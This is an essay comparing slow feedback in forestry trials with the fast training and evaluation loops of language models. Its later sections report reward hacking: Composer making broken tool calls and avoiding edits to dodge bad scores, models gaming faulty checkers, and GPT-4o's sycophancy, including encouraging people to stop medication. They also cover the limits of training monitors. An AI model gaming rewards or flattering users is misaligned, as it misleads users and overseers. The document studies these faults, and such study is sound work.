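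The players' main mistake was to neglect beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions and found that on average they accounted for only 34 percent of it. He compares this to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. Foresters can make a similar mistake. When the fault appears in 60-year-old spruce in the example forest, only 100 hectares show it, but another 5,900 hectares are growing toward that age. A forester who responds only to visible damage will underestimate the affected area by a factor of sixty.

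Players also blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had produced. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise and fall, although demand had risen once and then stayed flat. If people make this mistake over a few simulated weeks, they will probably do worse over decades, when there are many more outside events to blame.

In an earlier experiment of Sterman's, each participant made investment decisions alone for a simulated economy. They made the same kinds of mistakes as the players, even with perfect information and no time limit, so too little information and time probably wasn't the only cause.

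Practice only partly helps people manage delays. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 people, mostly management students, launched a simulated product five times. They set its price and production capacity every quarter for about ten years, and new capacity took four quarters on average to arrive. Their profits averaged 13 percent of what a deliberately naive rule would have earned in the first trial, and 63 percent by the fifth. But they improved largely by remembering how big the market had been in earlier trials. They got no better at handling the markets in which sales boomed and collapsed most sharply, even though they saw accurate results immediately and made nearly 200 rounds of decisions. A forester on a 100-year rotation has much less chance to learn from practice, because they won't see even one crop through from planting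 to harvest.

Experience in the industry doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, mostly from Norway's fishing sector, each managed a simulated fish stock as its sole owner, with no rivals. They still built 60 percent too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level. These findings suggest that getting the results is only part of the problem, though none of them shows how much worse people do as the delay gets longer.

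### The foresters' case for caution

If mistakes are this hard to correct, people can at least try to make fewer. Plochmann and David Mason defended this approach in Maunder and Mason's 1969 interview. Mason said that foresters, unlike a washing machine manufacturer, have to "make the steps secure as you go along".

Neither man wanted foresters to refuse change. Mason said they must not oppose it, but should not be "stampeded" into something they might later regret. Plochmann admitted that foresters and universities had "slept for too long" when it came to training people for recreation and land-use planning, and that other professions were now trying to take over that work.

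Caution limits losses while people wait for results, but it can cause other losses, as German foresters found with Douglas fir. They feared that an unknown disease or insect might wipe out this foreign tree twenty to forty years after planting, so they planted it in small groups among beech, spruce and pine. If the Douglas fir died, the rest of the stand would survive. Instead it grew well above its neighbours and blew down in storms. Plochmann called the technique "completely wrong". A year after publishing his account of the damage done by pure spruce, he wanted to grow Douglas fir in large pure stands, which it forms naturally after fires on the Pacific coast.

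By planting Douglas fir in small groups, the foresters limited their risk as they intended, but they learned only how the tree does in such groups, which is poor evidence about how it does in a stand of its own. They also grew less of a tree that, according to Plochmann, adds wood much faster than the native species on many sites.

Whether that was a bad choice depends on how likely a disaster was. Suppose a new species yields 40 percent more than the native one if it stays healthy, and nothing if disease strikes. On average, it yields more than the native species if the chance of disease is below about 29 percent, since 1.4 × 0.71 is roughly 1. If the chance is 10 percent, the new species yields 26 percent more on average, and a cautious forester gives up that gain on every hectare he keeps in the native species. He may still be right, because someone with only one forest can't spread the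 loss over many others. A trial on a few hectares would also give him much of the information he needs, provided he plants it the way he would plant the whole forest.

Caution also favours whatever people are already doing. In 1830 it was a reason not to replace oak with spruce. By 1900 spruce was the familiar crop, with yield tables and decades of good results. Caution was then a reason not to adopt Gayer's mixed forest, even though a second crop was also untested on much of the land planted with spruce.

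## How did foresters try to get results sooner?

Besides limiting how much they planted, foresters looked for ways to learn about a hundred-year crop sooner. Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues (2018) point out in *Maintenance of long-term experiments for unique insights into forest growth dynamics* that an agronomist can test a new potato in about 100 days. Foresters compared stands of different ages and predicted the harvest from the height of young trees. They also set up plots that their successors could keep measuring. In warmer countries they could grow trees on much shorter rotations, which gives a rough test of how much it helps to get feedback faster.

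### Comparing stands of different ages

A forester who wants to know how spruce grows over a century can measure stands aged 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in one summer and plot their volumes against age. He can then read the curve through those points as the history of a single stand.

Comparing stands of different ages assumes that a 20-year-old stand will grow into something like the 100-year-old one. The stands therefore need equally good soil, similar seed and the same treatment, and growing conditions must have stayed the same. Suppose a forester correctly measures 300 cubic metres per hectare in a 50-year-old stand and 500 in a 100-year-old stand, and concludes that a stand adds 200 in its second fifty years. If conditions have improved and the older stand held only 240 cubic metres per hectare when it was 50, it added 260, so his estimate is almost a quarter too low.

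Conditions have changed a great deal. Using plots from nine European countries, Pretzsch and colleagues estimated that Scots pine stands now reach the volume of an old stand 50 years sooner than stands planted a century earlier did. Foresters' choices can also distort the comparison. If they plant mixed forest on good land and pure spruce on poor land, mixed forest will look more productive than it is. The oldest stands are also the ones that survived storms and beetles, so they may not be typical.

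The method can't show how a second crop will grow until foresters have planted one. Wiedemann's 1923 study compared Saxon stands from 1700–1730 with stands from 1825–1845. The later stands were at least 40 years old by 1885, so someone with good records of the earlier crop could have started the same comparison decades before Wiedemann did.

Even on suitable sites, a single measurement can mislead. Adam Schwappach, a founder of forest growth research, published a yield table for oak in 1905 based on 133 plots, 99 of which he had measured only once. He overestimated how well oak stands make up for the trees that foresters remove. After measuring the plots again, he had to publish a new table in 1920.

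### Predicting the harvest from height

To use a yield table, a forester measures the height of the largest trees in a stand and looks up the stand's age. The forester then finds the curve that passes through that height at that age, follows it to the planned felling age, and reads off the volume. Foresters use height because thinning, the removal of some trees before the final harvest, hardly affects it. Many German tables label each curve by its site index, the height the trees should reach at age 100.

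A forester can make this forecast when a stand is 30 or 40 years old, which saves half a century or more of waiting. But the forecast is only right if the stand stays on its curve. The curves come from stands that grew in the past, so the forester is assuming that future conditions will be similar. According to FAO, early estimates in temperate countries have tended to be too low for crops with rotations of more than 40 years, while foresters growing teak have had to lower their estimates as the stands aged.

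Spruce has outgrown some of the tables. One table from the 1960s stopped at a site index of 40 metres, but the best plots in Pretzsch's *Density and growth of forest stands revisited* reached 47.9, so he had to use an extension to the table.

Plots at Brechfa in South Wales, where foresters began planting dozens of species in the 1950s, allow a check on early forecasts. Offler and Reynolds (2026), in *The Brechfa forest plots*, compare two estimates of yield class, a grade based on the average volume of wood a hectare can produce each year. Earlier researchers made the first estimates when the trees were 33 to 39 years old, and Offler and Reynolds made the second when they were 63 to 67. Of the 15 plots with both estimates, four stayed in the same class, five rose and six fell. Veitch's fir rose from 12 to 18, overtaking two other firs, and noble fir fell from 28 to 22.

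Part of this movement is probably measurement error. The coast redwoods were hard to measure, each species had only one plot, and most of the 15 species have no yield curve of their own, so the researchers used one from a similar species. Still, these estimates came about halfway through the trees' first 65 years, and 11 of the 15 needed changing. Even a perfect forecast would have covered only the crop already growing.

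### Plots that outlast their founders

Foresters including Schwappach and Bernhard Danckelmann believed that only long observation would settle such questions. From 1870 they founded research stations to maintain permanent plots. A national association followed in 1872 and an international one in 1892, and both set common measurement rules so that researchers could compare plots in different places.

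A typical thinning experiment worked like this. Foresters marked out neighbouring plots of a quarter to half a hectare in a stand of one age. On one plot they removed only dead, dying and unsound trees, and on the others they thinned moderately or heavily. They returned every few years to measure the trees and recorded all the wood that they had removed or that had died. Average yearly growth between two surveys is then

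(volume now + volume removed since the last survey − volume at the last survey) ÷ years between surveys.

If a plot held 400 cubic metres of wood per hectare seven years ago, holds 430 now and had 54 removed in between, it has grown by 84 cubic metres per hectare, or 12 a year. Leaving out the removed wood would give about 4 a year. The total yield of a plot is the wood still standing plus everything removed since the start.

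Researchers can attribute differences between neighbouring plots to the treatment because the plots have the same soil and weather. If they replant and continue for another rotation, they can also compare two crops on the same land. The method assumes that each plot gets its planned treatment throughout the experiment. It mainly shortens the argument about causes once a result appears, because the trees still take just as long to grow.

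Even within one crop of trees, early results can differ from later ones. In 1927 researchers at Schwabach in Bavaria planted Scots pine from several seed sources. Pine from Bamberg produced less wood than the others until it was 50 years old, but has since overtaken them. The trial had only one plot of each, so chance or a difference in soil could explain the reversal. In a Bavarian trial of Douglas fir that began in 1961, all the seed sources grew about equally well at first. By 2015 the best had produced about 500 cubic metres per hectare more than the worst. Norway spruce planted alongside also kept pace at first but later fell behind most of the Douglas fir.

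Permanent plots are easy to lose, and replacing their records would take another century. Pretzsch and colleagues say that the founders knew they would not live to benefit from the plots, and that later managers have often given them up to save money. People also damaged some of the unthinned spruce plots by taking wood from them during both world wars. At Brechfa, researchers considered 43 of the 92 plots still viable in 2022. Britain's forest research agency no longer has formal responsibility for the site, and there is no budget for new work there.

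### The thinning gain that faded

Foresters have argued since the 1790s about whether thinning increases the total wood a stand produces. Georg Ludwig Hartig and Heinrich Cotta, two founders of German forestry, thought it did, because thinning removes weak trees that take up room. Others believed a stand left alone would produce the most.

The Prussian research station's early results for beech showed up to 40 percent more growth after heavy thinning than after light or moderate thinning, according to *Stand density and growth of Norway spruce and European beech* (Pretzsch, 2005). Schwappach relied on this result in a yield table he published in 1911, which showed much better growth for beech stands with a loose canopy.

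Two decades later, Wiedemann re-examined the same plots and could not confirm the large advantage. Schwappach agreed that he had mistaken a temporary spurt for a lasting gain. The long-run gain was only 2 to 15 percent. Schober returned to the data in 1972 but could not settle the matter. Foresters had changed the treatments or thinned the comparison plots irregularly, so he could still compare light with moderate thinning in only 6 of the 37 test series.

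Records for spruce in southern Germany were better. Pretzsch analysed 22 thinning experiments with 127 plots and 1,209 full surveys, the oldest dating from 1882. He first compared each thinned plot's growth between surveys with that of an unthinned neighbour over the same years. Growth averaged about 4 percent higher on plots that kept at least 80 percent of the maximum density, and could be as much as 50 percent higher on plots that kept 60 to 80 percent.

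He then compared total yields on plots more than 50 years old, and the advantage disappeared. Only 2 percent of the results were higher than those of the unthinned neighbours. On very fertile land, his model gives an unthinned stand a total yield of 2,549 cubic metres per hectare by age 100. A stand kept at half that density, mainly by removing smaller trees, produces 1,879, or 26 percent less. On less fertile land the yield fell less, from 1,485 to 1,318, and on very poor land thinning may have raised it slightly.

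The short-term and long-term results are compatible. After a thinning, the remaining trees have more light, water and nutrients, so they grow faster. But they become large sooner, and large trees add less wood for the space they occupy. Thinned spruce can outgrow unthinned spruce until the average trunk is about 20 centimetres across, and after that it falls behind. The early gain is also small in absolute terms, because a young stand doesn't add much wood.

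So a forester who ran a ten-year trial in fifty young stands instead of five would have measured the early gain more precisely and been more confident in the wrong conclusion about the harvest. Pretzsch suggests that consistent results on thinning may take a century of observation. The oldest experiments have only recently covered a full spruce rotation.

His estimates have also changed. In his 2005 study of nine spruce and ten beech experiments, moderately and heavily thinned spruce produced 3 to 7 percent more than lightly thinned spruce while young, but between 3 percent less and 2 percent more when mature. The difference in mature spruce is close to no effect, whereas the later study found clear losses on good land. Individual stands of both species varied widely.

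Foresters still had good reasons to thin. On the most fertile sites, halving the density increased the expected diameter of the largest trees at age 100 from 46.5 to 72.7 centimetres, and a forester may prefer fewer, thicker trunks. Thinning also makes a stand more stable. But foresters were wrong to expect more wood in total. Those without an unthinned plot nearby to compare can still easily make this mistake, because forests in general have been growing faster and they may credit their thinning for the increase.

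### Shorter rotations and the South Australian pines

Rotations in northern Europe run from 60 to 120 years. Roberge, Laudon and colleagues (2016) note in *Socio-ecological implications of modifying rotation lengths in forestry* that longer rotations give foresters fewer chances to change what they plant. If long rotations were the main obstacle, we would expect growers of fast-maturing trees to find and fix declines much sooner than the Saxons did.

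The best case for this view is South Australia, where the second crop of pine yielded about 30 percent less than the first. Growers there began planting large areas of radiata pine, a Californian species, around 1920 and planned to fell it after about 35 years. In 1966 Andrew Keeves published maps of site quality for the first and second crops in two forest reserves. Powers (1999) reports in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* that the best grade had almost vanished by the second crop and most areas had dropped by at least one grade.

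On these sandy soils, burning the branches and litter after felling had held back the second crop of pine by encouraging weeds, drying the ground and reducing the supply of nitrogen. When researchers in the 1980s left the branches and litter on the ground instead, young second-crop trees grew faster than the first crop had. Controlling weeds and adding nitrogen had a similar effect. Many people had suspected that pine was somehow poisoning the soil, much as German foresters had blamed spruce. If they had been right, growers would have needed another species.

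Foresters acted before the decline was fully explained. Early attempts to correct it failed, but trials of intensive weed control and fertilizer in the early 1970s went well, and from 1976 foresters applied both to all second plantings despite the cost. By 1990, 24 years (about two thirds of a rotation) after Keeves's paper, they had reported that the decline was corrected.

These researchers relied on short trials, like the foresters who overestimated the gain from thinning, but they reached the right answer. This is probably because lack of nutrients and competition from weeds hold a pine back from its first years, so a remedy can also show its effect early, whereas thinning helps at first but reduces the amount of wood later. A short trial is therefore most useful when researchers already have some idea of when the effect should appear, which can be hard to judge even with soil treatments.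 Powers writes that in nearly all field experiments, clearing surface material from a site helped young trees survive and grow, although he considers a steady supply of organic matter vital to the soil in the long run.

He also describes a treatment in Louisiana that seems to have raised one crop at the expense of the next. Before planting two kinds of pine, researchers burned the site and broke up the soil on some plots with machinery, which increased the first crop's yield. They felled the trees after 22 years and replanted without repeating the mechanical work. Ten years later, the new crop had 56 percent less wood than the first in one species and 38 percent less in the other. Lasting soil damage is a plausible explanation, because about 34 years after the original work, the worked plots still had hard layers that roots struggle to get through. Some of the shortfall might also come from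 not repeating the treatment. On a spruce rotation, the first crop would still have been young and growing well.

Good results can also hide a loss of fertility. Powers distinguishes between what a stand produces and what its site could produce. Better weeding or faster-growing trees can raise actual production for a while even as the soil's potential falls. *Analysis of long term productivity and productive capacity* (2014), a report from the Australian forestry research body FWPA, covers radiata pine on infertile, fine-textured soils, using plots that researchers first analysed in 1961. The second crop was 5 to 8 percent less productive than the first without much fertilizer, but over 30 percent more productive with large amounts of phosphate. A grower who saw only the heavily fertilized plots would have no reason to suspect the small loss on the others.

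### Three crops in Swaziland

The South Australian reports also led Evans to start his measurements in Swaziland in 1968, before anyone had established a problem there. His plots are spread across the Usutu forest, which covers about 62,000 hectares. The table gives average volumes in cubic metres per hectare from two of his analyses, the first published in 1996 and the second updated about four years later.

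| Soil | Plots | Age in years | First crop | Second crop | Third crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite and gneiss (most of the forest) | 24 | 14 | about 297 | 284 | 302 |
| Granite and gneiss, updated | 38 | 13–14 | not given | 294 | 326 |
| Phosphate-poor (13 percent of the forest) | 10 | 14 | about 301 | 248 | 255 |
| Phosphate-poor, updated | 11 | 13–14 | not given | 244 | 255 |

Evans calls the first-crop figures unreliable and probably a little too high, because he had to reconstruct them. He measured the second and third crops directly. On the granite and gneiss soils, the third crop was taller than the second by a statistically significant margin. The earlier decline on the phosphate-poor soils was roughly 18 percent of volume, if the reconstructed figure is accurate. Growers have been treating those soils with phosphate, though not on Evans's plots.

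Evans's first results had looked worse. In 1975 he reported signs of a general decline, but in 1978, with more than 100 matched plots, he found few statistically significant losses. Frequent results had produced a false alarm, but they also allowed him to correct it within three years. A forester who got the same false alarm from a 100-year crop might have changed species across a whole district before anyone could check.

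### Chinese fir

Chinese fir shows that a short rotation is not enough. By the 1990s, growers in subtropical China had planted about 6 million hectares of it, mostly in pure stands that they felled young for small poles. Chinese researchers reported that productivity fell by about 10 percent from the first crop to the second, and by up to a further 40 percent from the second to the third. The third crop would then be as much as 46 percent below the first (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). Another team found that the second crop had 26 percent less volume than the first. Evans found it hard to get data on how widespread the losses were.

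In 1995, two researchers, Ding and Chen, concluded that the main problem was probably the loss of nutrients and soil after growers burned the debris, not the fir itself, and they urged growers to stop burning. FAO adds that growers often took whole trees and cleared all the organic matter, and that they worked the soil in ways that let in grass and bamboo. This diagnosis is close to the South Australian one, but Evans reported no comparable recovery. One possible reason is that local people used the foliage, bark and sometimes the roots, so leaving them on the ground would have meant going without them. Villagers who raked litter from German forests were in a similar position.

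### What the comparison supports

| Crop | Rotation | First report of decline | Diagnosis | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxon spruce | At least 80 years | 1923 | Unsuitable sites, especially wet clay; other causes also proposed | No single remedy; some beech planting from the 1920s |
| South Australian pine | About 35 years | 1966 | Loss of organic matter, and weeds | Reported complete by 1990 |
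| Swazi pine | 15–17 years | 1975, as a general decline; later confirmed only on a small area | Phosphate-poor soil | Phosphate treatment under way by 1997 |
| Chinese fir | Short | By 1992 | Burning, erosion and removal of organic matter | None reported by about 2000 |

The shorter rotation reduced the wait for a first sign. Wiedemann's study came about 200 years after the earlier Saxon stands were planted, while Keeves's came about 45 years after large-scale planting began in South Australia. It's less clear that the shorter rotation sped up the diagnosis. Powers traces the main explanation for the spruce decline to research from 1939 onwards. On heavy, badly drained clay, the channels left by the roots of the old broadleaf trees slowly filled up. Water then collected in wet seasons and kept the spruce roots shallow, so the trees suffered in droughts. This explanation came 16 years after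 Wiedemann's report, which is faster than in South Australia, but many people went on believing that conifers always ruin the soil, so agreement took far longer.

These cases suggest that a short cycle helps when someone measures each crop and can find the cause of a decline and change the practice behind it. All of this happened in South Australia. In China, researchers had reports of losses and a likely cause, but there is little sign that growers changed their practices.

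With only four cases, it is hard to isolate the effect of rotation length, because the species, soils and climates also differed. Researchers in the 1970s knew much more about soil chemistry and experimental design than Wiedemann did in 1923, and South Australian growers could buy fertilizer that Saxon foresters of the 1820s could not. Evans could also start early in Swaziland because he had read about Australia. A better test would compare short and long rotations side by side, using one species on one type of soil.

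Even that test would be complicated, because felling more often also changes the treatment. In a century, a site on a 20-year rotation loses wood and nutrients to five harvests, while a site on a 100-year rotation loses them to one. Roberge and colleagues expect shorter rotations to be generally worse for soil nutrients and water. A forester who shortens the rotation to learn faster may therefore cause a decline that a longer rotation would have avoided. A good result from Swaziland also doesn't prove that slow-growing spruce is safe in Saxony.

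### Testing new species today

Foresters in Britain now have to choose new species without the trial results they would like. Pests and diseases have led to restrictions on planting Corsican pine and larch, and now spruce in southern England. But large-scale species trials mostly stopped in the late 1960s, mainly to save money, and did not resume for nearly 40 years. One series, planted in 2012, includes 42 species from 116 seed sources. Offler and Reynolds cite an estimate that it takes two rotations to test a new species properly and be confident about how to manage it. On a 50-year rotation, the 2012 trials would be complete in 2112.

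In the meantime, researchers are using old plots like those at Brechfa. In March 2024, nine species there were growing about as well as foresters would expect of Sitka spruce, a common timber tree in Britain. The early plantings did not include Sitka spruce, so Offler and Reynolds had to compare the plots with a computer estimate of its growth on the site. That estimate was a yield class of 20, while researchers in 1998 had put it at 14 to 16. The number of promising species depends a good deal on which figure is right.

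The plots also had some late failures. Low's fir, a tree from western North America, still seemed to be thriving in 1987, roughly thirty years after planting began at Brechfa. By the 2024 survey, all the Low's firs had died, probably because the site was too wet. Foresters who ended the trial at thirty years would have recommended the species. A storm blew down many of the trees in December 2024, so if Offler and Reynolds had measured the plots a year later, they would have lost much of their evidence.

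## What do fast training and evaluation loops catch?

Engineers who train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, get their first results within seconds and can often fix a fault the same day, while foresters wait decades for the results of a species trial. The argument from speed rests on this difference, and there is good evidence for it.

### From a gradient step to a rollback

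Developers train and test a language model in several feedback loops, with the faster loops nested inside the slower ones. The shortest is the gradient step, a single small adjustment of the model's numbers. Periodically, engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and test it on tasks kept out of the training. When a version looks good enough to release, they run a wider set of evaluations. They may then run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users of the old one. If something goes wrong after release, the developer can roll the model back, returning everyone to the previous version.

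The durations below are rough, because they depend on the size of the model and on how carefully a company tests.

| Loop | Typical duration | What developers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | Seconds to minutes | Whether the training score is improving |
| Checkpoint test | Minutes to hours | How the model does on tasks outside its training |
| Pre-release evaluation | Days to weeks | How it does on many tests of ability, safety and behaviour |
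| A/B test | Days to weeks | Which version users prefer |
| Release and rollback | Days | How it behaves when everyone uses it |

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster loop for training Composer, a model that writes and edits code in the programming tool Cursor. The developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Composer's score, called the reward, comes from the reactions of real users, who usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The developers collect these reactions, adjust the model, test it and release the new version in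 about five hours. At that pace, they could complete about 175,000 cycles in one 100-year spruce rotation.

Composer's developers soon found two faults in their reward. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, and the developers had been discarding any example with an incorrect call. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never earn a bad score. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward again.

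Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because programmers who want working code will object when they don't get it. That is plausible for programming, where people can usually see quickly whether they got what they wanted, but the argument is weaker when users can't judge the answer themselves.

### When the score rises and quality falls

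Composer's faults are examples of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without achieving what the developers wanted. A common cause is the use of a reward model. Human ratings are expensive, so developers collect a limited number and use them to train the reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model apologized more and more until training collapsed.

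Early in training, a higher reward usually means a better answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra words have stopped helping. Quality measured by a better standard therefore rises at first and then falls, even though the reward keeps going up. This is called reward over-optimization.

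The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring overoptimization with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

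They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged but has it write *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original model, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

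- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *R* is the improvement over the original model, *α* reflects the early gain, and *β* reflects how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from 24 million answers would reach *d* = 4, where the gold score would be no higher than the original model's, although the proxy score would be higher than at the peak.

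Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The researchers also used the reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much collecting fresh ratings during training would help. If developers divide a run into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by *βd* log *k*. This estimate supports the argument from speed, although the researchers derived it from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. It also implies diminishing returns, since going from one stage to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred.

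In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion adjustable numbers and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence developers allow. Once *K* passes log *M*, more optimization brings no further gain and risks making the answers worse. Developers can therefore estimate a safe stopping point before they start training. Collecting ten times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 30,000, raises the best achievable gain by only about 11 percent.

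### Why researchers can see the turn

Researchers can catch over-optimization during a single training run, often within hours, because they have a second, better measure. Without the gold model, Gao and his colleagues would have seen only a rising proxy score, much as the foresters saw only good timber surveys.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong but the checker gives the same verdicts. Training proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same records. Any monitor that relies only on those records must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, and checking more often with the same checker doesn't change this.

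In their experiment, a small language model had to rewrite strings of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the true results and used what they found to correct the training, 95.2 percent were correct. They had used some of the model's starting examples to teach it to cheat, so an ordinary model might not have failed so badly.

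A good second measure can also warn developers before training begins. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. With only 124,416 possible situations, a computer could work out exactly which facts settled each decision. The researchers trained models on a faulty reward that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. A model can always pass this check by citing nearly everything. Over 150 training steps, the faulty reward reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. Models trained on the exact score averaged 0.871.

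Before any of this training, the researchers tested the faulty reward on pairs of prepared explanations and found that it preferred the worse one about one time in five. The test predicted the kind of failure they would get, but it was less useful for predicting the severity, because that varied when they repeated the experiment with other models and settings.

Most developers don't have an exact score. For medical and scientific questions, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of reference judges instead. One automatic grader agreed with the panel 76 to 82 percent of the time and another 92 percent. Training exploited the better grader's mistakes less, but still exploited some of them throughout.

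Developers can also use a detector that flags unusual outputs during training, such as the one described in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Stopping training when the detector gave a warning produced better models than continuing, as judged by GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the detector relies on extra information, namely the assumption that unusual outputs tend to be bad. It would probably miss a bad output that looked normal.

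### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with a fault that its tests had failed to catch. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch felt its behaviour was slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever the facts, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged it, but none of its release tests measured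 it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted alarming conversations online. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) report that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

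The feedback delay was therefore about two days, and the correction took about two more. OpenAI published its main explanation on 2 May, a week after the release. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up data had probably made the problem worse. It called this an early assessment, so the cause was not yet fully established. Many people were exposed even in those few days, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

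The case is good evidence for the argument from speed, since no forester could have replaced a bad planting so quickly. But the faster loops had all run before the release, and their results had supported it. The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers at the time. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that such tests are themselves a form of training. A company that keeps an update only if it improves a user metric is optimizing for that metric, whatever the engineers intended. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

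OpenAI did have a second measure, its expert testers' impressions, but didn't give it enough weight. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions first. These changes address the fault OpenAI found, but experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully solving sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

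Two days may also be close to the best case for detection. Sycophancy affected all kinds of users and was easy to show in a funny or shocking screenshot. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect only a few people and would never spread on social media. They propose a permanent system for collecting user reports, like the US system for vaccine side effects, so that someone can notice when many people describe the same problem.

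### Learning from deployment

OpenAI also gives a more general reason for releasing models step by step. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that could solve only toy problems. On that view, developers could learn little about AGI from weaker systems, so the best they could do was practise being careful. OpenAI therefore held back GPT-2, an early language model, at first. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, problems should appear while they are still fairly small, developers can use what they learn to make the next system safer, and society has time to adapt.

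The GPT-4o case gives this argument some support. By releasing its models, OpenAI learned that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Its safety tests had focused on other things, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have learned this without letting people use the product.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that gradual release is useful for now but disputes three assumptions behind the longer-term plan. One is that AI will remain a tool under human direction. He expects competition to push companies to remove people from decisions wherever they slow things down, which would leave fewer people able to correct mistakes. Another is that ordinary economic life will continue, with people keeping their property, basic rights and access to what they need to survive. If it doesn't, society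 may not be able to adapt, however much warning it gets.

Mowshowitz's third objection is to the assumption that progress will be smooth. A more capable model might have new abilities that defeat the safety methods that worked on earlier ones, and those abilities could also make the failure far more dangerous. Years of good results would then be misleading, much as a healthy first crop of spruce was a poor guide to the second. Mowshowitz thinks several past models, including GPT-4, already looked like jumps. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". The disagreement is largely about how closely the next system will resemble the current one, and neither side can settle that by pointing to past releases.

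Mowshowitz adds that releasing a model does more than provide information. ChatGPT's release, for example, brought a great deal of money and attention into AI, which affected safety whether or not progress was smooth. He thinks developers should release models gradually only if they also use the results to decide when to stop.

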